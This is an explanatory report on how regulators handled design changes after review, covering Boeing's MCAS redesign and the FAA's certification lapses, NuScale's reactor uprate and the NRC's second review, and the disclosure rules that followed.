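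In 2019 an FAA spokesman told reporters that the change had not required another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. At lower speeds, he said, an aircraft often needs larger control movements. Boeing had reasoned the same way, and the argument has the weakness described earlier, because an aircraft that MCAS pushes into a dive speeds up. The spokesman was also defending a judgement that Boeing had made, since the FAA's key certification engineers had not known about the redesign and so could not have decided in 2016 that it was harmless.

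The FAA also reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Its draft report, dated 8 February 2019, identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances", meaning breaches of the rules. The second aircraft crashed a month later, and the FAA never finished the report.

The House committee treated that conclusion as evidence against the rules, and it is hard to disagree. The Department of Transportation OIG likewise found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the process had still produced a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. If both are right, a manufacturer could comply with the certification rules of the time while the FAA's safety engineers assessed a version of the software that no longer existed. (Congress changed the law on disclosure in late 2020.)

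### Would a second review have caught the danger?

Suppose that in April 2016 Boeing had sent every FAA office a single page giving the new limit and speed range for MCAS and explaining that high g-force was no longer needed to activate the software. There are good reasons to doubt that anyone at the FAA would have read it and stopped the programme.

Several of the worst features of MCAS were older than the redesign. It had always used one sensor at a time, and Boeing had always assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, before the redesign, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. If the FAA's engineers had applied the same methods to the new figures, they might well have reached the same answer.

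Boeing seems to have done roughly that. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the company's hazard analysis after the crashes. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change. Boeing decided that it did not need to reclassify an unwanted activation in normal flight, which remained "major", two steps below catastrophic.

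This seems to conflict with the lack of any documented analysis after the high-speed version, and with the Lion Air investigation's reported finding that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed. But the accounts may be compatible. A simulator pilot who reacted after the assumed four seconds would have stopped the stabilizer at about 1.1 degrees, and so could have tested the new software without experiencing most of the extra movement it could command. This is a guess, but it shows how a repeat test can miss the change it is supposed to examine.

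The tests also left out the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Boeing's engineers only made the stabilizer move and watched how the pilot coped, so an FAA engineer who received the results would have seen a pilot dealing with one problem. The FAA engineer would also have had trouble objecting to Boeing's assumption about pilots, because Boeing had based it on the FAA's own guidance.

If an FAA engineer had asked Boeing in the summer of 2016 what MCAS did when it received faulty angle-of-attack data, he might have got a wrong answer in good faith. That June, an adviser to Boeing's authorised representatives asked a colleague the same question and was told that "MCAS shuts down immediately". It did not, as both crashes later showed. Teal, who approved the redesign, told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

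The scope of the review was another obstacle. For a modified aircraft, the rules directed attention to what the manufacturer had changed and what the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside that scope because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. MCAS did depend on the sensors, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the process did not cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones. A reviewer who had looked at the sensors anyway would have found reasons for concern. Bloomberg later counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other causes had damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

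Even a specialist who objected might have been overruled. In January 2017, the same month the FAA gave up the autoflight assessment, an FAA expert panel concluded that the protection of the MAX's rudder cable against engine debris did not meet the required level of safety. At least 13 technical specialists, four managers and a pilot agreed. Senior managers overruled them, and the FAA certified the design.

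However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members studied the certification most closely, believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to safer design changes. It argued that Boeing used the stabilizer to alter the feel of the control column, which the regulations had never anticipated. In the panel's view, FAA staff who understood this would have demanded an issue paper, and work on it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. But Boeing was already using the stabilizer this way before March 2016, so the argument supports close FAA attention from the start more than it supports a second look at the redesign.

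A better argument for a second look is that the redesign made old weaknesses dangerous. Without the g-force condition, a false reading from the one sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down in ordinary flight. The 2012 simulator result also mattered more, because a slow pilot reaction now let the stabilizer move much further. Anyone who knew both the 2012 result and the 2016 limit had reason to question the "major" rating. With a "catastrophic" rating, the use of a single sensor would have been very hard to defend.

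Boeing recorded the ten-second test result in its coordination sheets from July 2015 onwards, including the March 2016 revision that raised the limit. The FAA did not have the sheets and, according to the House committee, did not know about the result. The outcome of a second review would therefore have depended on what Boeing sent. If Boeing had only corrected the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in its summary, the FAA would probably have approved the change. If FAA engineers had also received the assumptions and the test result, they would have had a fair chance of catching the problem, provided their managers backed them.

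The manual is a simpler case. The FAA official agreed to remove MCAS from the manual because Boeing said it acted only far outside normal flight. If the official had known that it could now act at ordinary speeds, that reason would no longer have applied, and even a non-engineer could have seen this. It is much less certain that a paragraph in the manual would have saved either aircraft. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the first crash had never read about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing had described it to airlines. The NTSB reported that they discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor, and that the flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the switches were apparently back on when MCAS activated for the last time.

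### The criminal cases

The courts dealt mainly with what Boeing told the training officials. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. Prosecutors then tried one of the pilots, Forkner, alleging that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS had been extended to low speeds and had concealed this from the FAA. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, and a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement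 with Boeing, worth about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and in November the judge dismissed the charge at their request. Victims' families asked a federal appeals court to revive it.

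## What happened when NuScale raised its reactor's power after approval?

The NRC approved NuScale's 50-megawatt reactor module in 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, when NuScale had already been planning to sell a 77-megawatt version for more than two years. NuScale completed its application for the larger version that same month. The NRC accepted the application for review in July and approved the design on 29 May 2025. In this second review, the NRC assessed the extra power and settled several safety questions that the first review had left open.

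### From 45 to 77 megawatts

A NuScale plant has several small reactors, called modules, in one large pool of water. NuScale's early talks with the NRC ran from 2008 to 2016, with a pause in 2011, according to the NRC's *Pre-Application Review* page. During those years, NuScale raised each module's planned output from about 45 megawatts of electricity to 50. It applied for certification at 50 megawatts on December 31, 2016, and the NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017.

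In June 2018, during the review, NuScale announced that the module could produce 60 megawatts but left the application at 50. When the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, Electricity Forum's *US NRC issues final safety evaluation for NuScale SMR* described plants of up to twelve 60-megawatt units, although the NRC had evaluated a 50-megawatt unit. That November, two months after receiving its first standard design approval, NuScale announced that the module could produce 77 megawatts.

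Nuclear Engineering International gives the ratings of the first design, and the NRC's final safety evaluation gives those of the second:

| | First design | Second design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per module | 160 MW | 250 MW | up 56% |
| Electricity per module | 50 MW | 77 MW | up 54% |
| Modules per plant | 12 | 6 | down 50% |
| Heat per plant | 1,920 MW | 1,500 MW | down 22% |
| Electricity per plant | 600 MW | 462 MW | down 23% |

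The old and new modules both turn about 31% of their heat into electricity, so the extra output comes almost entirely from the core producing more heat. NuScale compared this to the power increases that utilities carry out at existing nuclear plants, and said that more analysis and test data had shown it could get more power from "essentially the same" module.

There was some room to do this. The core uses ordinary reactor fuel at about half the usual length, and even at the higher power each length of fuel produces less heat than in today's large reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted this in the NRC's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). (US460 is NuScale's name for the six-module plant, and US600 is its name for the earlier one.)

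### What more heat does to a reactor without pumps

Water circulates through a NuScale core without pumps. The fuel heats the water, which rises through a central channel called the riser. The water then cools as it passes over the steam generators and sinks back down through the downcomer, the space around the riser. This circulation continues because cool water is denser than hot water.

A reactor with pumps can carry away more heat by pumping faster. In a NuScale module, the push on the water depends on the temperature difference between the hot and cold sides, while friction grows with roughly the square of the flow. The heat carried is proportional to the flow times the temperature difference. If the vessel stays the same, these relations give:

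flow ∝ heat^(1/3)

temperature difference ∝ heat^(2/3)

With 56% more heat, the flow rises by only about 16% and the temperature difference by about 35%. This simplified calculation shows why a passively cooled reactor responds to more power mostly by running hotter. Hotter water needs higher pressure to keep it from boiling, and NuScale raised the operating pressure to 2,000 pounds per square inch, about 136 times normal air pressure. The committee traced several other changes to that increase, including stronger vessels and different steels.

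The core also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, and the pool has to absorb this heat. A few hours after shutdown, the decay heat is roughly 1% of full power, or about 1.6 megawatts in the old module and 2.5 in the new one. Six new modules release less decay heat into the pool than twelve old ones, but each new module must transfer 56% more through its walls.

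In an accident that drains water from the reactor vessel, valves open and let steam into the steel containment vessel around it. The pool cools the containment from outside, so the steam condenses on the inner surface, collects at the bottom and flows back to the core. Opening the valves causes an initial spike in pressure and temperature, according to the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*. Running the reactor at higher pressure therefore means the containment has to withstand more. NuScale raised the containment's design pressure from 1,050 to 1,200 pounds per square inch and its design temperature from 288 to 316 °C, according to the NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report of the NuScale, Power, LLC Standard Design Approval* (2022). NuScale also narrowed the passage through the valves so that steam would escape more slowly.

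Steam generators can develop a problem called density wave oscillation. Water enters the bottom of each coiled tube, boils on the way up and leaves as steam. If the inflow dips briefly, the water boils sooner and a lighter, steamier section travels up the tube. This changes the pressure in the tube a moment later, which changes the inflow again, and under some conditions the flow keeps oscillating. The oscillations can wear out the tubes, which separate the radioactive water around the core from the steam going to the turbine.

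Passive cooling can also redistribute the boron that operators dissolve in the water to absorb neutrons and hold back the nuclear reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into nearly pure water. If enough of that water collects in the downcomer and then flows into the core, the reaction could restart. Reviewers had worried about both boron and the steam generators at the lower power, so the uprate did not create either problem.

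### Which analyses NuScale reused and which it redid

World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval* reported that NuScale described the new version as having the same fundamental safety case as the old one. This was true of the main idea, that the reactor cools itself for 72 hours without electricity or human action, but less true of the parts. NRC staff noted "a significant number of design changes" from the certified version in their *Acceptance Review of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023).

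Staff and the advisory committee both did what they called a "delta" review, focusing on the higher power and related design changes. The committee looked hardest at anything affecting how the reactor controls the nuclear reaction, removes decay heat or keeps radioactive material inside. Staff also sorted equipment by its safety role and contribution to risk, and reviewed the most important equipment in the most detail. For the least important equipment, they mainly checked that a failure would not disable a safety system, and sometimes looked only at samples.

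NuScale kept the reactor's overall layout, passive cooling and type of fuel. It could also reuse a method for deciding how far emergency planning must extend from a plant, because the NRC had approved that method in 2022 for NuScale plants generally.

NuScale used the first design's methods as a starting point, but it could not simply carry over the results and had to redo much of the accident analysis. The two main methods, one for accidents that lose cooling water and one for other accidents, were at Revisions 1 and 2 when the committee reviewed them in 2020. Both had reached Revision 5 by the time the NRC issued the approved versions in May 2025, according to its *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*. NuScale also submitted new methods for predicting steam-generator oscillations and for showing that the core would stay shut down during long periods of passive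 cooling.

NuScale also needed new evidence for the new steels. It chose a martensitic stainless steel, which is strong but hard to weld, for much of the containment vessel. In 2022 NRC staff knew of no nuclear plant anywhere that had used it for a pressure vessel. NuScale changed the lower part of the reactor vessel to a different stainless steel and asked for exemptions from rules written for the steels in older reactors.

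NuScale's draft application for the new design still contained analysis of the old one. NRC staff examined the draft in autumn 2022 and found that the section on cooling the spent fuel pool had the same heat loads as the earlier application. It referred to 12 modules instead of 6, and it used the old plant's volume and heat to calculate how fast the pool would lose water. Boeing's out-of-date certification plans had the same fault. But NuScale had sent the NRC an unfinished draft so that staff could find such gaps, and they found this one before the formal review began.

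NuScale had tried to streamline the draft application by including only what it thought the NRC needed to reach its findings. The NRC's staff thought this might have removed information they needed to judge safety, including details of the core design that the first application had given.

### The design kept changing during the second review

NuScale completed its submission on 1 January 2023. In March the NRC declined to formally accept it because the submission lacked test data and analysis on steam-generator oscillations. NRC staff listed five "high impact technical issues" that could delay the review, two of them about the new steels. They also listed 17 other topics they needed more information on before they could set a reliable schedule.

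NuScale supplied the missing material in July, and the NRC accepted the application on July 31. The NRC's *Acceptance for Docketing of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023) lists three more high-impact issues, including how changes to the flow restrictors at the steam generators' inlets would affect accidents. Staff also wrote that in recent months they had learned of design changes made since they finished evaluating the first design. When staff briefed the advisory committee in August 2024, the NRC was tracking ten high-impact issues.

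NuScale revised the application twice after that acceptance, in October 2023 and April 2025. In November 2024 the NRC issued a plan for an extra audit of NuScale's supporting documents. The agency describes the audit's purpose in two ways. Its *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents* page says the audit concerned "Changes Made to the Application", while the title of its *Audit Plan for the Staff Review of the NuScale Power, LLC Standard* (2024) refers to confirmatory reviews and NuScale's answers to staff questions. The audit is not good evidence that the reactor itself changed in late 2024, because an application can also change when the applicant corrects or explains something. The plan is dated 7 November but gives 18 September as the starting date. *Audit Summary for the U.S. Regulatory Commission Supplemental Audit During Phase A* (Chowdhury, 2025) reported on the audit a week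 after the approval.

NuScale's clearest change of approach during these years concerned the steam generators. It stopped trying to show by testing that it could avoid harmful oscillations, and decided instead to allow some, mostly during startup and at low power, and limit the damage. Operators will record how long each module spends in conditions that favour oscillation, stop at a set limit and inspect the tubes. NuScale also submitted calculations to show that the accident analyses already in the application covered the effects of an oscillation.

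NRC staff stated which of these revisions each finding relied on. The draft of the NRC's *Reactor*, the chapter on the core, based its findings on the October 2023 revision and later changes to it. The final version based them on the revision dated 9 April 2025, seven weeks before the NRC approved the design. If NuScale had changed the core again in May, anyone comparing the new revision with the evaluation could have seen that the evaluation covered an older version.

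### The main technical objections

The most serious objection to the first design was about water without boron collecting in the downcomer. It came up at advisory committee meetings in early 2020, three years after the NRC accepted the application. NuScale added holes to the riser so that the water would mix, and it was still filing the supporting documents that June.

The fix worked only partly. In the NRC's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the committee explained that once the emergency valves opened, the water level fell below the new holes. Within a few hours, the water in the downcomer could have too little boron. If operators added water to restore normal cooling, they might push this diluted water into the core and restart the reaction, possibly damaging the fuel. NRC staff replied that these events would not damage the core. The committee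 did not fully agree and asked for more analysis, but it recommended approval and left the recovery procedures to any company that later built a plant.

At least one member of the NRC's own staff also objected, filing a formal written disagreement called a non-concurrence. It argued that NuScale had overlooked some ways for the boron to become diluted. In reply, an NRC manager acknowledged that NuScale had itself found shortcomings in how it followed up on the possible hazards it had identified, but the agency still approved the design.

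The second design went a long way towards meeting these objections, as a comparison of the committee's two letters shows:

| Issue | First design, 2020 | Second design, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Boron dilution | Holes in the riser stop helping once the emergency valves open | Holes at several heights, and baskets of boron that dissolve into the returning water |
| Core restarting after shutdown | NuScale needed an exemption from an NRC design rule | No exemption requested |
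| Gas build-up after an accident | Sampling pipes might let radioactive gas out | A device in each module removes oxygen without needing power |
| Emergency valves | Five per module, with long-term testing still to come | Four per module, with testing complete |
| Steam-generator oscillations | Design not yet validated | Time limits and inspections, with further proof from the first module to run |

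Some committee members had argued in 2020 that NuScale should strengthen the reactor instead of asking for an exemption. Most members thought the exemption was acceptable because the restart would be slow and reach at most 2% of full power, but NuScale ended up doing roughly what the minority wanted.

NuScale's calculations, which used cautious assumptions, still show only a small boron margin between the shut-down core and a restart. NRC staff ran their own simulations of the water flow and concluded that the core would stay shut down. The committee accepted this but recommended that NuScale quantify how cautious its assumptions were, and that operators show enough margin each time they load new fuel.

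NuScale's estimate of the chance of core damage rose slightly, while its estimate of the chance of a large release of radioactive material fell to a negligible level, mainly because new flow restrictors would slow leaks from pipes outside the containment. The committee found that both estimates, which are for a reactor nobody has run, met the NRC's safety goals by a wide margin.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has warned that several small reactors on one site could be riskier than one large reactor if owners save money on staff or safety equipment. NuScale's answer, recorded in the NRC's evaluation, is that the modules share only one safety system, the pool, and that the pool can cope with an accident in one module while the others shut down. This answer is stronger on the equipment than on the combined risk, because NuScale calculated the risk in detail for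 a single module and used the results to draw conclusions about several.

In 2022, critics of a planned NuScale plant for Utah utilities predicted that the gaps in the draft application would cause delays, Utility Dive reported. NuScale said it would fix the gaps and still file that year. It filed on time, but the NRC took seven months to accept the application, largely because of the oscillation problem that its staff had pointed out in the draft.

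Not everyone at the NRC agreed with the final result either. In *Final Safety Evaluation Report for the NuScale US460 Standard Plant Design*, Sampson (2025) told NuScale that the design met the requirements. The last page of this letter lists a new staff non-concurrence, but the letter does not describe the disagreement.

### How much time did the first review save?

The NRC announced that it had finished the second review "ahead of schedule and under budget". It had planned for 24 months and took 22. How this compares with the first review depends on when the clock starts:

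| Counting from | First review | Second review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal acceptance | About 41 months | 22 months | 19 months |
| NuScale's submission | 44 months | 29 months | 15 months |

The smaller difference is probably fairer, because the official 22 months leave out some earlier review work. The NRC agreed in March 2023, four months before it formally accepted the application, to start reviewing the parts that the missing oscillation data did not affect.

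The saving in effort looks larger. The advisory committee held 70% fewer meetings with NuScale and NRC staff than in the first review, and wrote one letter instead of 28. The committee credited its new approach, in which one member read each chapter and looked for important differences. This was possible only because there was an earlier design to compare against.

Still, the first review does not fully explain the second's speed. The committee had already begun concentrating on the most important issues in 2020, and Margaret Doane, then the NRC's top staff official, praised the method at the time, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. The committee could have used the same method on an entirely new reactor. Political pressure may also have helped, since the White House was pressing the agency to move faster, according to Camacho (2025), *NuScale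 secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*. But the NRC had set its 24-month schedule in July 2023, so pressure in 2025 can explain little more than the last two months saved.

The second review also had to cover three parts of the design that the NRC had refused to treat as settled in 2020: a shielding wall, the gas-monitoring system and the steam generator tubes. The tubes alone delayed the second application for months. If the agency had resolved the oscillation problem in the first review, that review would have taken longer, but the second would probably have been shorter.

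The first review took more than 40 months and shortened the second by at most about 15 to 19 months. That was a poor use of time if the first review's only purpose was to prepare for the 77-megawatt version.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for cost. The NRC (2025) announced the approval without saying what the second review cost. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025) put federal support for designing and licensing NuScale's plant at more than $575 million, but did not divide it between the two versions.

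### Did the system work, or did it certify the wrong reactor?

On the favourable reading, the rules worked as intended. NuScale could not sell a 77-megawatt module under its 50-megawatt approval, so it declared the change and supplied new analyses. The NRC refused to start the full review until it had the steam-generator data. The redesigned reactor was also better in several respects than the original, even though it produced more heat. NuScale added several safeguards that the specialists had asked for, whereas Boeing had removed one when it redesigned MCAS.

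The less favourable reading is that the certification wasted effort. The NRC took about six years, from March 2017 to January 2023, to certify a 50-megawatt module, and for most of that time NuScale was already advertising a more powerful one. The agency's technical staff finished their review in August 2020, but turning their conclusions into a formal rule took another 29 months. By then NuScale had written an application for the more powerful module.

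Each reading is right about part of the process. The technical review was worth doing, because it exposed the boron problem and gave the second review something to build on. The 29 months that followed are much harder to defend. NuScale needed the staff's technical work from 2020 for its second application, but it hardly needed the certification rule, since it finished that application in the month the NRC certified the first design.

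Certification did benefit NuScale, which could tell investors and customers that it had the first certified small reactor in the United States. As Power Magazine's *NuScale's 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* explains, a certified design stays valid for 15 years, and later reviewers have less freedom to reopen it than they do with a standard design approval. The older design therefore has the stronger legal status, even though the committee had more doubts about it. A buyer could still choose the older design, but would have to resolve the open questions when applying for a licence.

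### Orders and construction

Neither version of the reactor is producing electricity. The Utah utilities planned to build the first plant using the 77-megawatt module in Idaho, but they cancelled the project in November 2023 as costs rose, while the NRC was still reviewing the design.

When the approval came in May 2025, NuScale had no firm order and hoped to book one by the end of the year. Its South Korean partner, Doosan, was already manufacturing 12 modules. NuScale was also doing engineering work for a six-module plant in Romania, whose owners did not expect to make a final investment decision until late 2025 or early 2026. In September 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned utility, agreed with NuScale's sales partner ENTRA1 to work on developing up to 6 gigawatts of NuScale plants, which would take about 78 modules. The agreement did not include a purchase of reactors.

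Any American buyer must also get a licence for its own site. Since August 2025, NuScale has been working with the NRC to prepare for licence applications that would use the 77-megawatt design.

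## What must manufacturers now report when a reviewed design changes?

The FAA expects makers of large aircraft to tell it promptly when a change would materially alter safety information they have already submitted. In December 2020, Congress ordered the agency to require this (section 105 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act). By mid-September 2026 the FAA had still not issued a final rule and was relying on non-binding guidance. Owners of nuclear plants are bound by an older rule. They must check each planned change against a list of criteria and get the NRC's approval first if it meets any of them.

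### What section 105 covers

Section 105 applies to companies that hold or want a type certificate for a large aircraft. It leaves out supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design. The FAA must obtain five categories of "safety critical information":

- The design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can operate a critical flight control, or change the flight path or airspeed, without a command from the crew.
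- The same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, along with how they show the crew which mode they are in.
- Any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic.
- Any handling quality that would break the rules if software did not correct it.
- The system safety assessment for the automatic systems above, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

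In its 2024 proposal to put the law into effect, the FAA gave MCAS and the pitch software on Boeing's 777 as examples of software that corrects handling. A manufacturer would find it hard to deny that such software belongs in that category, because it adds the software when the aircraft would otherwise fail a handling rule. The category for dangerous failures is easier to avoid, because it covers only what the company "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. A company that underrates a failure would not have to report it under that category.

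After the first submission, the law also requires manufacturers to disclose any newly discovered information, or any change to the design or the analysis, that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA gives the example of a company that finds an error in its fault calculations and realises that it has misstated how likely a hazard is. The company would have to report the error even though the aircraft had not changed.

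Finally, the FAA must set several milestones during certification at which it assesses whether changes have made a system "novel or unusual". A feature is novel if the existing design standards were not written to cover it. The FAA then writes a special condition, an extra rule for that particular aircraft. Without later checks, a system first classed as a small modification can keep that classification however much the manufacturer changes it.

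### How the FAA has put the law into effect

Section 105 requires the FAA to mandate disclosure but leaves the form and timing to the agency, so manufacturers have no specific deadline until the FAA sets one. The agency has worked on these requirements in several parts since 2023.

The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* divides changes to an FAA-approved design into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change before sending the FAA any data, as long as it uses a method the agency accepts. For a major change, it must supply the data and show that the change and the areas affected comply with the rules.

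The FAA reasoned in July 2023 that all five categories of safety-critical information concern airworthiness, so a change that materially alters this information cannot be minor. The draft of the FAA's *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* gave agency staff and manufacturers' authorised organisations six months to revise their procedures. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA adopted the policy in November 2023. But manufacturers still classify their own changes, and the FAA described the draft as guidance without the force of law.

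At the start of a project to modify a certified aircraft, the manufacturer must also list all new systems and all intended changes to existing ones in a single document, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The draft policy that the FAA (2023) put out for comment covered large helicopters as well as aeroplanes. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, so a single list would have helped FAA engineers find it. But the list includes only what the manufacturer knows at the start, and Boeing redesigned MCAS about four years into the project.

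For changes made during certification, the FAA has issued a series of temporary notices. *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023) took effect on 20 November 2023 and lapsed a year later. The FAA issued its replacement, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2025), almost four months after that, on 17 March 2025. That notice also lapsed after a year, and the FAA issued the current one, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026), a week later. The gaps probably made little difference in practice, since manufacturers still had to show that their designs complied with the safety rules. But the gaps suggest that the FAA expected to have a permanent rule sooner.

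In its current notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, the FAA asks manufacturers to report a possible change once it is "more likely than not" that they will adopt it, or once information they submitted earlier is no longer valid or sufficient. The FAA does not want a report on every idea, because engineers try many that they later drop. The notice states that it does not bind the public.

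### The proposed rule

The rule that the FAA proposed in January 2024 would be binding. It would work in stages:

1. The manufacturer submits a certification plan with its application, including a schedule of milestones and the date on which it hopes to receive the certificate.
2. Within a year of applying, or six months before the hoped-for date if that is earlier, it adds the safety-critical information to the plan.
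3. From then on, it reports any change that would materially alter this information within three business days of discovering it.

Submissions and updates would have to go to the FAA itself. Sending them to the manufacturer's own authorised employees would no longer count.

The FAA defines "materially alter" broadly. A change qualifies if it could affect an assumption behind the certification (including assumptions about pilots' behaviour and training), the FAA's decision about how closely to be involved, or the evidence that the design complies with a rule. A manufacturer would therefore have to report a change that made the FAA's earlier decision to delegate a document look unwise, even if the company thought the new design was safe.

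The proposal would also apply to aircraft already in service. Within 90 days of the rule taking effect, certificate holders would have to submit any safety-critical information they know of but have not yet given to the FAA or an authorised organisation. The FAA does not expect them to reanalyse old designs or interview former employees. A company would count as knowing something if a current manager, an authorised representative or an employee involved in certification knows it. This would make it harder for a company to deny knowing about a problem that its engineers knew about.

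The FAA says the proposed rule would cost manufacturers very little because they already supply most of the information. The rule would mainly add a deadline and requirements to label the information as safety-critical and send it directly to the FAA. The MAX certification lacked all three, so they could matter a good deal even if the amount of paperwork stays the same.

The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024) extended the comment period to 9 May 2024. The March 2026 notice still described the rulemaking as under way, more than five years after Congress passed the law.

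The FAA has tightened its practice without waiting for the rule. It approved a smaller version of the MAX, the 737 MAX-7, in August 2026, and said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and system safety assessments (FAA, 2026). For the original MAX, it had handed approval of the two main assessments covering MCAS back to Boeing. But the FAA can choose to review less on the next aircraft, whereas a binding rule would apply to every manufacturer.

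### The MCAS redesign under the proposed rule

Suppose the 2024 proposal had been in force throughout the MAX project, which Boeing began certifying in 2012.

| Date | What Boeing did | What it would have owed the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Completed its first year of certification | Details of MCAS, including its limit of about 0.6 degrees and the handling problem it corrected |
| 30 March 2016 | Approved the low-speed version with a 2.5-degree limit | A report by Monday 4 April |
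| June 2016 | Agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS activated | A further report, if the change was material |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Submitted the two safety assessments | Earlier versions months before, with updates going to the FAA itself |

The report due on 4 April 2016 would have come about eleven months before certification. Boeing could hardly have called the redesign immaterial, because it changed both the limit and the conditions for activation. The redesign also undermined the FAA training official's reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual, and "materially alter" expressly covers assumptions about training.

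Under the looser wording of the current notice, Boeing could have had to report the change even earlier. The low-speed version became more likely than not at some point between the first test flights in January 2016 and the end of March. Boeing would have had to decide on the date itself, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the date was a few weeks off.

The milestones would have given the FAA another chance to assess MCAS. The manufacturer proposes the schedule, but the FAA assesses whether a changed system is novel, so Boeing could not have decided whether MCAS was novel by calling it part of the speed trim system. The policy on major changes would have added little, because it helps with alterations to an approved aircraft, and Boeing redesigned MCAS while the whole MAX was already under review.

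In its unfinished review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. If Boeing had owed a report on 4 April 2016, sending nothing would have been a breach.

Reporting would still have depended on Boeing's judgement. Its staff would have had to recognise the redesign as reportable, although the company believed that the low-speed version needed no new safety assessment. Nobody updated the certification plans at the time, and even with a deadline, staff could still have forgotten to report the change. Boeing would also have had to rate the danger. The law covers any system that changes the flight path without a command, but the FAA's explanation describes the covered systems as those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, so a company could cite it to exclude a system it had rated as only "major". Boeing could not have done so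 with MCAS, because it had rated an unwanted activation as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres.

It is harder to say whether the new rules would have required Boeing to report the 2012 simulator result that a pilot judged catastrophic. The FAA could say the result was reportable because it undermined an assumption about pilots. Boeing could reply that one pilot had judged the result catastrophic and the company had not. The rules would almost certainly have brought the new limit to the FAA's attention, but it is much less certain that they would have brought the test result, which would have shown the FAA's engineers why the limit mattered.

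The FAA would also have had to share the information internally. In 2016, its test pilots did not pass it on to its safety engineers. The proposal requires a manufacturer to tell "the FAA" and leaves the agency to inform its own staff. The current notice addresses both certification engineers and the staff who evaluate pilot training, but this helps only if both groups see the same updates.

### When a nuclear plant can change without asking

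American nuclear regulation starts from a written baseline. Each plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, how it operates and how it would behave in an accident. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations allows the owner to depart from that description without asking first, as long as the change does not alter the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence) and meets none of eight tests. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would:

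- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the report could happen, or in its consequences
- cause more than a minimal increase in how often important equipment could malfunction, or in the consequences
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the containment
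- depart from a calculation method that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

The first three lines each combine two tests. The last test has no close equivalent in the older aviation rules. A change might look acceptable only because the owner's engineers have switched to a more generous method of calculation. Under section 50.59, they can use such a method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose.

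A small change might be replacing a cooling pump that delivers 110 litres of water a second with one that delivers 105, when the accident analysis assumes only 100. If the new pump is as reliable as the old one and no operating limit changes, the analysis still holds and the plant's owner can install the pump without the NRC's permission. The owner keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. If the new pump delivered only 95 litres a second, engineers would have to redo the accident calculation, and the owner might then need permission.

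An owner who wanted to convert a licensed 50-megawatt NuScale module into the 77-megawatt version would need a licence amendment before reaching the eight tests, because a reactor's licence states its maximum power. The conversion would also fail some of the tests, because NuScale raised the containment's design pressure, which alters the limit for a barrier, and revised its main methods for analysing accidents. NuScale itself had no plant and no operating licence when it redesigned the module, so section 50.59 did not apply to it and it had to seek a new design approval.

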